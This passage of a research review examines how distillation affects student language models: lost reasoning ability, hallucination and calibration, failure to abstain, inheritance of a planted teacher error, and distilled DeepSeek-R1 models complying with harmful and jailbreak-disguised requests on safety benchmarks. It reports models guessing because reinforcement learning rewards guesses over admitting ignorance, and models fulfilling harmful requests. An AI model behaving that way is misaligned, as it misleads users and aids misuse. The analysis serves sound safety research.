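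The group also tried to stop students from learning the style. During training, they put ten examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt, so that the prompt already elicited the teacher's style. They removed the examples for the test. This reduced the loss in reasoning ability for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B less. Examples written by a Qwen model never helped.

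#### Training only on final answers

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with or without a reasoning trace. When the LessWrong group trained them on teacher answers without traces and turned reasoning on for the test, their performance fell less. This fits the explanation, since the training data contained no traces in the teacher's style.

But training without traces can also stop a model from reasoning at all. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that had an empty reasoning block in front of them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model then wrote a complete trace only 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% when it did write one, so it must have been right about 53% of the time when it didn't:

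$$0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times 0.53 \approx 0.80.$$

The problems on which the model still reasoned may have been easier, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Twist and colleagues largely prevented the failure on GSM8K by leaving the empty reasoning block out of the loss, so that training no longer taught the model to skip its reasoning.

### The teacher's content in the student's style

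If style causes the damage, a student that keeps its own style should be able to learn a teacher's content safely. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, built training data to test this on programming problems. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the parts that solved the problem. A small model decided where each should stop. The student then wrote the final answer. The table gives percentage scores on the programming tests LiveCodeBench and OJBench for this mixture and several other versions of the data.

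| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| All text by the teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 76.9 |
| Trace by the teacher, answer by the student | 47.9 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Trace by the student, answer by the teacher | 35.3 | 14.0 | 74.8 |
| All text by the student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| Content by the teacher, style by the student | 62.9 | 25.4 | 80.4 |

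The student got worse at programming when it trained on the teacher's solutions in the teacher's style, but improved when those solutions were mostly in its own style. This is good evidence that the content didn't cause the decline. Other rows are harder to reconcile with the LessWrong results. Training on text written entirely by the teacher left the AIME score unchanged, so the student lost ability in programming, the subject of the training data, but not in maths. The student did worst on LiveCodeBench when the teacher had written only the final answers, which seemed to be the safest part in the LessWrong experiment.

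The student also got worse when it wrote everything itself after seeing the teacher's answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. The researchers had DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student write 800 correct solutions unaided and 800 more with a correct solution in the prompt. They then trained the model on each set.

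| Training data | Tokens per solution | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Own solutions, unaided | about 12,000 | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Own solutions, written with the answer in view | about 2,000 | 20.2 | 65.5 |

A model that already has the solution has little reason to hesitate. In a comparison on 100 problems, giving the model the solution reduced words such as "wait" and "maybe" from about 180 per response to 9. Kim and colleagues argue that training on such confident text teaches a student to reason as if it knew the answer, even on new problems where it doesn't. The two sets of responses also differ sixfold in length, so the loss of hesitation may not fully explain why the student reasons worse.

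Changing only a model's voice, by contrast, can be nearly harmless. The LessWrong group had students answer the Alpaca prompts like a pirate, then trained them on those answers, and only their IFEval scores clearly fell. The harm seems to depend on whether the new style changes how the model works through a problem.

A teacher whose habits resemble the student's should then do less harm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader losses in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, and attributes this to a poorer match between teacher and student. However, the Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma may also have had more abilities to lose. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also identifies compatible thinking patterns as a condition for on-policy distillation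 to succeed.

### Hidden ability and lost ability

In their experiment with Claude's philosophical answers, de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether training on any extra answers would restore the student's ability, or only answers in its own style. When they mixed in 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic prompts, the model scored 69% on GPQA instead of 48%, close to its score before training. In a single run with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts, it scored only 39%. That student gave a final answer to just 53% of the questions, so much of its loss came from not finishing. But in a related run, the trained model also did worse than the original on the questions it finished, so unfinished answers don't explain the whole loss.

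Timing also mattered. When the student trained on its own answers only after learning from Claude, its score recovered to 71%, but it lost most of the behaviour that Claude's answers had taught it. Thinking Machines had a better result with on-policy distillation. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with an earlier version of the model as the teacher then brought the score back up to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

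A model can similarly seem to have forgotten facts that it still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. The researchers then retrained it on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to between 96% and nearly 100%, which would have been impossible if the model had lost the facts in the other half.

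Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this can happen in a small model of memory that uses keys, as Kaplan and colleagues' account of interfering facts does. Here all the keys have a part in common, and $\alpha$ sets how large it is. If $h_a$ is the model's internal representation of an old fact and $\bar\delta$ the average error gradient on the new facts, then training moves the old fact at a rate of approximately

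$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together towards the new answers. The model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the old facts survive, and undoing the shared shift restored almost all of those facts. Smaller changes specific to each fact also build up and cause lasting loss. The analysis covers recall, not reasoning, but it shows that a low score can come from hidden knowledge, erased knowledge or both.

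The LessWrong results probably include some of both. When the group gave Qwen3-30B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, up to 64 attempts at each Olympiads problem, the gap to the original model narrowed but didn't close. RL often but not consistently restored accuracy, and the group had done little to tune it. When the group trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students still recovered fully after training on their own old answers, but Llama-3.3-70B did not. It also did worse in both modes of the two-mode test, which the group could not fully explain.

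### How far the result generalises

The LessWrong study is a forum report that presents most of its results as charts. With 200 problems per test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between pairs are weak evidence. Which tests are affected may also depend on the setup. With de la Fuente and Conmy's animal-welfare data, training on another model's text lowered GPQA scores more than training on the student's own text did, but the two lowered MATH scores by about the same amount.

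Training settings also affect how much ability a student loses. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability when a model trains on specialised data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training subject can fall and then recover as training on reasoning traces continues, so a short run may exaggerate the harm. But more training doesn't reliably fix the problem. The student that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-120B's text was still worse at programming after up to nine passes over 80,000 examples.

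## Factual errors in distillation-only and reinforcement-trained reasoning models

Training a model to reason can also change how often it states something false. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its ordinary chat model on SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure factual questions. But OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor. Yao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how developers had trained each model. They compared models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with distillation alone.

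### Accuracy before and after reasoning training

Yao and colleagues tested each reasoning model and a non-reasoning counterpart on questions from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, whose quiz questions models answer correctly more often. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and a caveat applies to four rows.

| Reasoning model | Training | Test | Counterpart's score | Reasoning model's score |
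|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | TriviaQA | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL | TriviaQA | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | TriviaQA | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | TriviaQA | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation only | TriviaQA | 63.2 | 47.2 |

Some of the TriviaQA accuracies given for GLM, Qwen, DeepMath and MiMo may not be accuracies. The paper also prints these figures as results of a different test, in which a probe (a small classifier) tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. Most of the numbers printed for that test are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, apparently by mistake. The printed probe results also can't support the paper's claim that RL-only and distillation-only models lose the internal signs of uncertainty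 that a probe could detect.

Models with both stages of training gained a few points, and the others lost between 16 and 38. Some of this difference may come from size rather than training. The models that gained have at least 32 billion weights, while the ones that lost have 7 or 8 billion, and small models have more trouble with long reasoning anyway.

Yao and colleagues also compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model, but compared the students with base models. Khalil and Mourad's results suggest that assistant training can itself lower recall of facts. If so, V3 was easier for R1 to beat than the base models were for the students. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since GLM-Z1-32B was also compared with a base model and still seems to have gained 2.7 points. A fairer test of distillation would compare each student with an ordinary assistant trained from the same base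 model. Yao and colleagues used only released models and acknowledge that firmer conclusions would need controlled training runs.

### Repeated flaws and answers that contradict the trace

To find out how reasoning models go wrong, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read their wrong answers and look for two faults. In flaw repetition, the model returns again and again to the same mistaken idea. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the trace had reached. These are the percentages of wrong answers that showed each fault:

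| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In one example of flaw repetition, DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear. It produced a quotation and repeated it until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although the model never gave a final answer. Some of the repetition is therefore the same looping seen in small student models, and asking more quiz questions would not distinguish it from ignorance of the facts.

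In the paper's example of a mismatch between trace and answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. It tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace, then answered "Fred Hager". The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band. Both names were therefore wrong, so the mismatch didn't replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

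Mismatch was about as rare in the student as in GLM-Z1-32B, so of the two faults, only flaw repetition sets the student apart. But together they account for at most a fifth of the student's wrong answers. Yao and colleagues found neither fault in ordinary Qwen2.5 models, but those models write no reasoning trace that could repeat a flaw or contradict an answer.

### Expected calibration error

A wrong answer does less harm if the model was visibly unsure of it. To measure this, Yao and colleagues asked each model the same TriviaQA question ten times and took its most common answer. The share of the ten attempts that gave this answer served as the model's confidence. They then sorted the questions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

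$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in a group.

Suppose a model gives the same answer all ten times to 50 questions, and 43 of those answers are right. Its confidence there is 100% and its accuracy 86%. On another 50 questions its most common answer comes up six times in ten, and 25 of those answers are right, so confidence is 60% and accuracy 50%. Then

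$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.12.$$

That happens to be the figure for GLM-Z1-32B. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

| Model | Training, as Yao and colleagues label it | ECE of counterpart | ECE of reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
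| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The evidence against distillation comes mostly from Qwen3-14B, whose label is doubtful. Qwen's developers trained it with the same recipe as Qwen3-8B, which, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, included on-policy distillation as well as SFT. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned from teacher text alone, and its ECE rose by only 0.015, less than GLM-Z1-32B's fell. ECE also doesn't show whether a model became overconfident or underconfident.

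Yao and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that models hallucinate more the more training changes their weights. On average, training changed GLM-Z1-32B's weights more than three times as much as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's and nearly 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's.

### Why R1 looks worse than V3 on other tests

Li and Ng (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about R1 in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They used TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart, HalluQA, whose questions tend to draw out plausible but false answers, such as popular misconceptions. A second model judged whether each answer was truthful. In their third test, HaluEval-QA, the model being tested chooses the correct answer to a question from two candidates. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

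| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.2 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
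| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 can beat V3 on SimpleQA and lose to it on TruthfulQA because the two benchmarks score non-answers differently. SimpleQA accuracy counts only correct answers, while TruthfulQA counts any answer that asserts nothing false as truthful, including "I don't know". For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 24 right has 24% accuracy and gives 16 false answers. A model that answers all 100 and gets 28 right has 28% accuracy but gives 72 false answers. An accuracy score therefore can't show whether R1 had more factual knowledge than V3 or just declined less often.

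This doesn't explain HaluEval-QA, where the model has to choose. R1's score of 51.8% is close to chance. Li and Ng read 200 of the questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. They didn't do the same for questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so we know how R1 fails but not how often its reasoning corrects an answer.

The students' scores are hard to take literally. Random guessing would score about 50% on a two-way choice, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. Either it chose the false candidate far more often than the true one, or many of its outputs contained no usable choice. If its valid choices were random, it would get that score by making one in 23% of cases. Students often keep generating text until they hit a length limit, so I expect unfinished answers explain part of the low score, although the false candidates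 are also written to look convincing. The maths scores that Li and Ng list for the students don't show whether they had enough room to finish their answers in this setup, because the AIME 2024 figures match DeepSeek's published ones exactly.

DeepSeek built the 7B student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, but Li and Ng compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant. Some of the gap in truthfulness may therefore have existed before distillation.

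#### What reinforcement learning can and cannot explain

Li and Ng blame RL that rewards only the final answer. A model that gives one particular wrong answer every time earns a reward of 0 on every attempt, so the update is also 0 and the model stays confidently wrong. Learning is erratic even when the right answer comes up occasionally. If an attempt is right with probability $p$, their formulas imply that the variance of the update, relative to its squared mean, is

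$$\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 1 when half the attempts are right and 99 when one in a hundred is.

The theory can't directly explain the students' errors, because the students had no RL. Those errors would have to come from R1's traces, from the side effects of SFT or from the models the students started as. RL also doesn't always make a model less truthful. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B's base model with a reward for each reasoning sentence: 1 if Wikipedia evidence supported it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 otherwise. They added the average of these rewards to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 and its MATH-500 score from 35.7 to 75.5.

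*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey Yao co-wrote, treats it as an open dispute whether models trained with both SFT and RL hallucinate more. There is less dispute about models trained with only one of the two.

### Failing to say "I don't know"

Some questions can't be answered as asked. For example, a vet's prescription of 5 mg per kilogram doesn't determine a dog's dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing details, false premises and answers that nobody knows. It measures how often a model abstains, which can mean admitting ignorance, asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise.

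Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models is cleaner than the two above because it compares each student with the assistant it started from. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and s1.1, a model trained on about 1,000 R1 traces, against Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The students abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects of their reasoning training. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question from ordinary problems. The students often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

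When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems went up, but it abstained no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Its reasoning traces contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. The students had not entirely lost the ability to abstain, since they did so more often when given a system prompt listing situations that call for it.

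Kirichenko and colleagues did not test R1, so they could not show that the students got this habit from their teacher. DeepSeek's selection of training data may be enough to explain it in R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The company discarded every trace without a correct answer, so all the reasoning examples taught the student to finish with an answer. Even if R1 had abstained perfectly, the filter would have removed most of its abstentions.

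RL can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, through its stages of training. SFT and preference training made it abstain more in most situations, though SFT made it abstain much less when a question lacked necessary context. The last stage, RL with checkable answers, then reduced abstention, probably because a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets nothing.

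#### Newer models and longer reasoning

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models were better than others at flagging an item as unfamiliar when asked whether it existed. They did considerably worse when asked for its meaning, date or place as if it existed. But a larger reasoning budget didn't make them worse, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

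*HalluWorld* (2026) separates the effect of reasoning from that of training by varying the reasoning budget within the same model. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1% at its maximum reasoning setting. Claude's rate rose markedly only on questions about causes, from 19.7% to 27.1%, and most of that increase appeared at the lowest reasoning setting. A longer reasoning trace therefore seems to cause few additional hallucinations by itself. If a reasoning model hallucinates more than its counterpart, its training is the more likely cause.

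### The teacher's false answers or new ones

A student that guesses more will make more errors, but they may not be the same errors its teacher makes. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to compare the two models' false answers one by one, which neither Yao and colleagues nor Li and Ng did.

Counting the errors a student shares with its teacher wouldn't show that it inherited them, because language models often give the same wrong answer without one having taught the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models that are both wrong chose at random, they would pick the same option a third of the time. When both models were wrong, many pairs agreed much more often than that, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed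 more often, and so did more accurate models. Distillation usually makes a student more accurate, so it could increase the overlap with the teacher's errors without passing on any of them.

Testing for inherited errors again requires a control student that was not distilled from the teacher. Inheritance is measured by how many more of the teacher's exact wrong answers the distilled student repeats than the control does. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that two students trained by different methods often made the same wrong prediction, but the study had no such control, so the agreement could have come from shared training data.

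The best-controlled result comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. On jets where the student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the distilled student towards the teacher's errors. Two students with different architectures also made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher. This is direct evidence that specific mistakes can pass to a student. But these students learned the teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of classes, which contain far more information about each mistake than a language model gets from one sampled sentence.

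#### A planted error

*ErrOPD* (2026) tests language models by planting an error in the teacher. The teacher wrote lists of product IDs, and its developers had trained it to sometimes put the invented ID B0ZQXJ7V4K in seventh place. It did so in 148 of 800 samples, while the student never did before distillation. The student then learned on-policy, with the teacher scoring the student's own lists.

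Whether such an error can pass depends partly on the loss. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the two usual choices are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives the first token of the wrong ID a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.0001. That token contributes 1.52 to the forward KL but only about −0.0008 to the reverse KL. Training with forward KL therefore makes the student much more likely to learn the error, while reverse KL has almost no effect until the student starts to make the error by itself.

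Even with forward KL, the student didn't learn to write B0ZQXJ7V4K during the short training run. It learned to depart from the real ID where its teacher did, but it continued with different characters. It could learn the later characters of the false ID only after writing the earlier ones, which at first it hardly ever did. The student learned a simpler error more fully. With a teacher that stopped its list after the seventh item in 48% of samples, it learned to do the same in 25%.

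Ordinary SFT doesn't have this obstacle, because the teacher's text supplies the whole false string. A false statement that the teacher repeats in thousands of answers should therefore pass to the student quite easily. A false statement that appears once is less likely to pass, for the same reason that students learn few of their teacher's true facts. This is an inference from how the loss works, and testing it directly on factual questions would require the control described above.

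#### When the teacher rates a wrong answer higher

A teacher can also mislead a student when it only scores the student's answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 answers to each question and had larger Qwen models score them, as in on-policy distillation. They then checked how often a wrong answer scored better than a correct answer to the same question.

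| Teacher | CSQA (common sense) | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.6% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.9% | 50.4% | 65.6% |

On SuperGPQA, which covers specialist knowledge, the largest teacher scored the wrong answer above the correct one about two times in three. This may be partly because the score adds up the disagreement between teacher and student over every token without dividing by length, which gives a short wrong answer an advantage over a long correct one.

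*Distilling What Matters* (2026) proposes rejecting the teacher's guidance where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student keeps what it already had right. This should help with errors the teacher makes when it is uncertain, but it can do less about errors the teacher makes confidently.

### How overconfidence passes to the student

There is better evidence that students inherit a teacher's confidence than that they inherit its individual false answers. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a small student to answer multiple-choice questions. One student learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to the options, and the other from a probe trained on the same model's internal activity. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen option.

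| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answers | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's answers | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The student distilled from the probe serves as a control because its teacher was well calibrated. The gap between its confidence and accuracy was 15 points smaller than the first student's, although it was only slightly more accurate, so most of the first student's overconfidence came from imitating its teacher.

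A student can become overconfident even if its teacher is well calibrated. Suppose a teacher assigns its answers 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A smaller student that copies the 90% figure but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The teacher's confidence was based on knowledge the student lacks. Similarly, training a model on facts it hasn't already learned can teach it to make unsupported claims.

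Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied an extreme version of this. The teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher had extra information in its prompt, such as an expert's demonstration or feedback on an attempt. This information could justify near-certainty in the teacher's answers. The student learned on-policy to match the teacher, including its stated confidence, without seeing the information.

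Their correction leaves the reasoning part of the training alone and replaces the confidence statement. The student attempts each question $K$ times, and the new target is the share of attempts that succeed,

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct attempt $a_k$ and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions, with accuracy worked out from the reported confidence and gap:

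| Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
| Teacher sees a demonstration | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 |
| The same, with corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| Teacher sees feedback | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 |
| The same, with corrected confidence | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 |

Distillation narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in all eight combinations of model, subject and method, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as trapping models in severe overconfidence. Stated confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and copying an informed teacher left much of that overconfidence in place. The correction shows that the remaining overconfidence was avoidable, since accuracy stayed about the same.

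The effect could be larger when models carry out tasks over many steps as agents. A student's early mistakes lead it into situations its teacher would seldom have encountered, where the teacher's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the student is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers have hardly tested whether calibration transfers to smaller agents.

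#### One answer per prompt

Overconfidence may also come from training on a single sampled answer per prompt, which hides the teacher's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 this way on biomedical questions. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

With five answers per prompt, the average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones rose from 0.319 to 0.353. The students' variability also followed the teacher's more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.138 instead of 0.071, though both figures are low. In another experiment, students trained on identical teacher answers varied slightly more than the teacher, so this kind of training does not always narrow a student's answers. These models are also tiny by current standards. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples cover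 many similar prompts, and a large student might recover some of the teacher's uncertainty by learning from them together.

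## Refusal of harmful requests in the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek's six distilled models fulfil plainly harmful requests much more often than R1 does. Five of them started from models without assistant training, so distillation had little refusal to remove. Several evaluations nevertheless compare these five with finished assistants from the same families. Only a comparison between the 70B model and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which DeepSeek built it, can show directly how distillation changes a model that already refuses harmful requests.

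### The students and R1

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and the models distilled from it on 310 plainly harmful requests from a test called StrongReject and 250 WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
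| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |

Even the largest student is 29 points behind R1 on the plain requests, but R1 has no clear lead over it on the disguised ones. The 1.5B student did better on the disguised requests than on the plain ones, perhaps because it often failed to understand the disguised ones.

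These scores are stricter than a count of refusals because Llama Guard, the automatic judge, assessed the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Across the R1 family, both parts were safe in 41.1% of StrongReject responses, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so 63.5% of the answers were safe.

R1's own score depends on whether it runs with the filter that DeepSeek's official service adds. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 then decides whether to retract them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a safety score of 89.3% on the HarmBench test with the filter and 35.0% without it. The score without the filter is low partly because R1 tends to fulfil requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Jiang and colleagues took some of their settings for R1 from the official service. If they also ran the model there, the filter may have raised R1's score of 84.7%.

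R1 also seldom refuses outright. On DeepSeek's set of 1,120 test questions, R1 without the filter declined 5.6% and gave unsafe answers to 25.2%. It gave relevant answers that acknowledged the risk to the remaining 69%. A distilled model could therefore reproduce R1's cautious behavior closely and still score poorly on a test that counts only refusals.

### The student that started as an assistant

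Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70B student with both its starting model and R1. GPT-4o classified the responses, and these are the percentages it considered safe:

| Model | AirBench (breaches of laws and company policies) | MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | Misuse of a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 |
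| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 |

The student was less safe than Llama, its starting model, on all three tests. On AirBench, R1 was almost as safe as Llama, so matching the finished R1 can't fully explain why the student got worse. The code interpreter results are more consistent with the student copying a permissive teacher, since R1 scored 21 points below Llama and the student scored 27 below. In a fourth test, which simulated phishing conversations, the share rated safe fell from 4% for Llama to zero for the student, but R1 and V3 also scored zero.

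The change in safety varied by subject. On AirBench, the student scored more than 20 points lower than Llama on security risks but 11 points higher on hate and toxicity. The student also did not simply become more willing to answer. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, compared with Llama's 96.8%, a difference of five prompts. When one prompt asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information.

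The student's unsafe answers may also do more harm than Llama's. On AirBench prompts where both models gave unsafe answers, two automatic scorers rated the student's as more helpful to the person asking. A compliance rate doesn't measure this effect of the student's greater ability.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the two models directly, on 350 pairs of responses selected with a safety check. GPT-4o judged Llama's response safer in 45.7% of pairs and the student's in 32.3%. But the student's response was judged safer 76.6% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, the base model from which Meta had made the assistant. Distillation seems to have weakened Meta's safety training while leaving much of it in place.

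### The Chinese-language evaluation

In Chinese, the same student improved. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students on risky questions from CHiSafetyBench. They measured how often each model refused, responded responsibly with constructive guidance, or gave a harmful answer. The group had already run this test on R1 in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

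| Model | Refused | Responded responsibly | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary assistants, average | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% |
| Six R1 students, average | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.48% | 50.32% | 6.91% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.08% | 53.78% | 3.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.60% | 67.17% | 0.00% |

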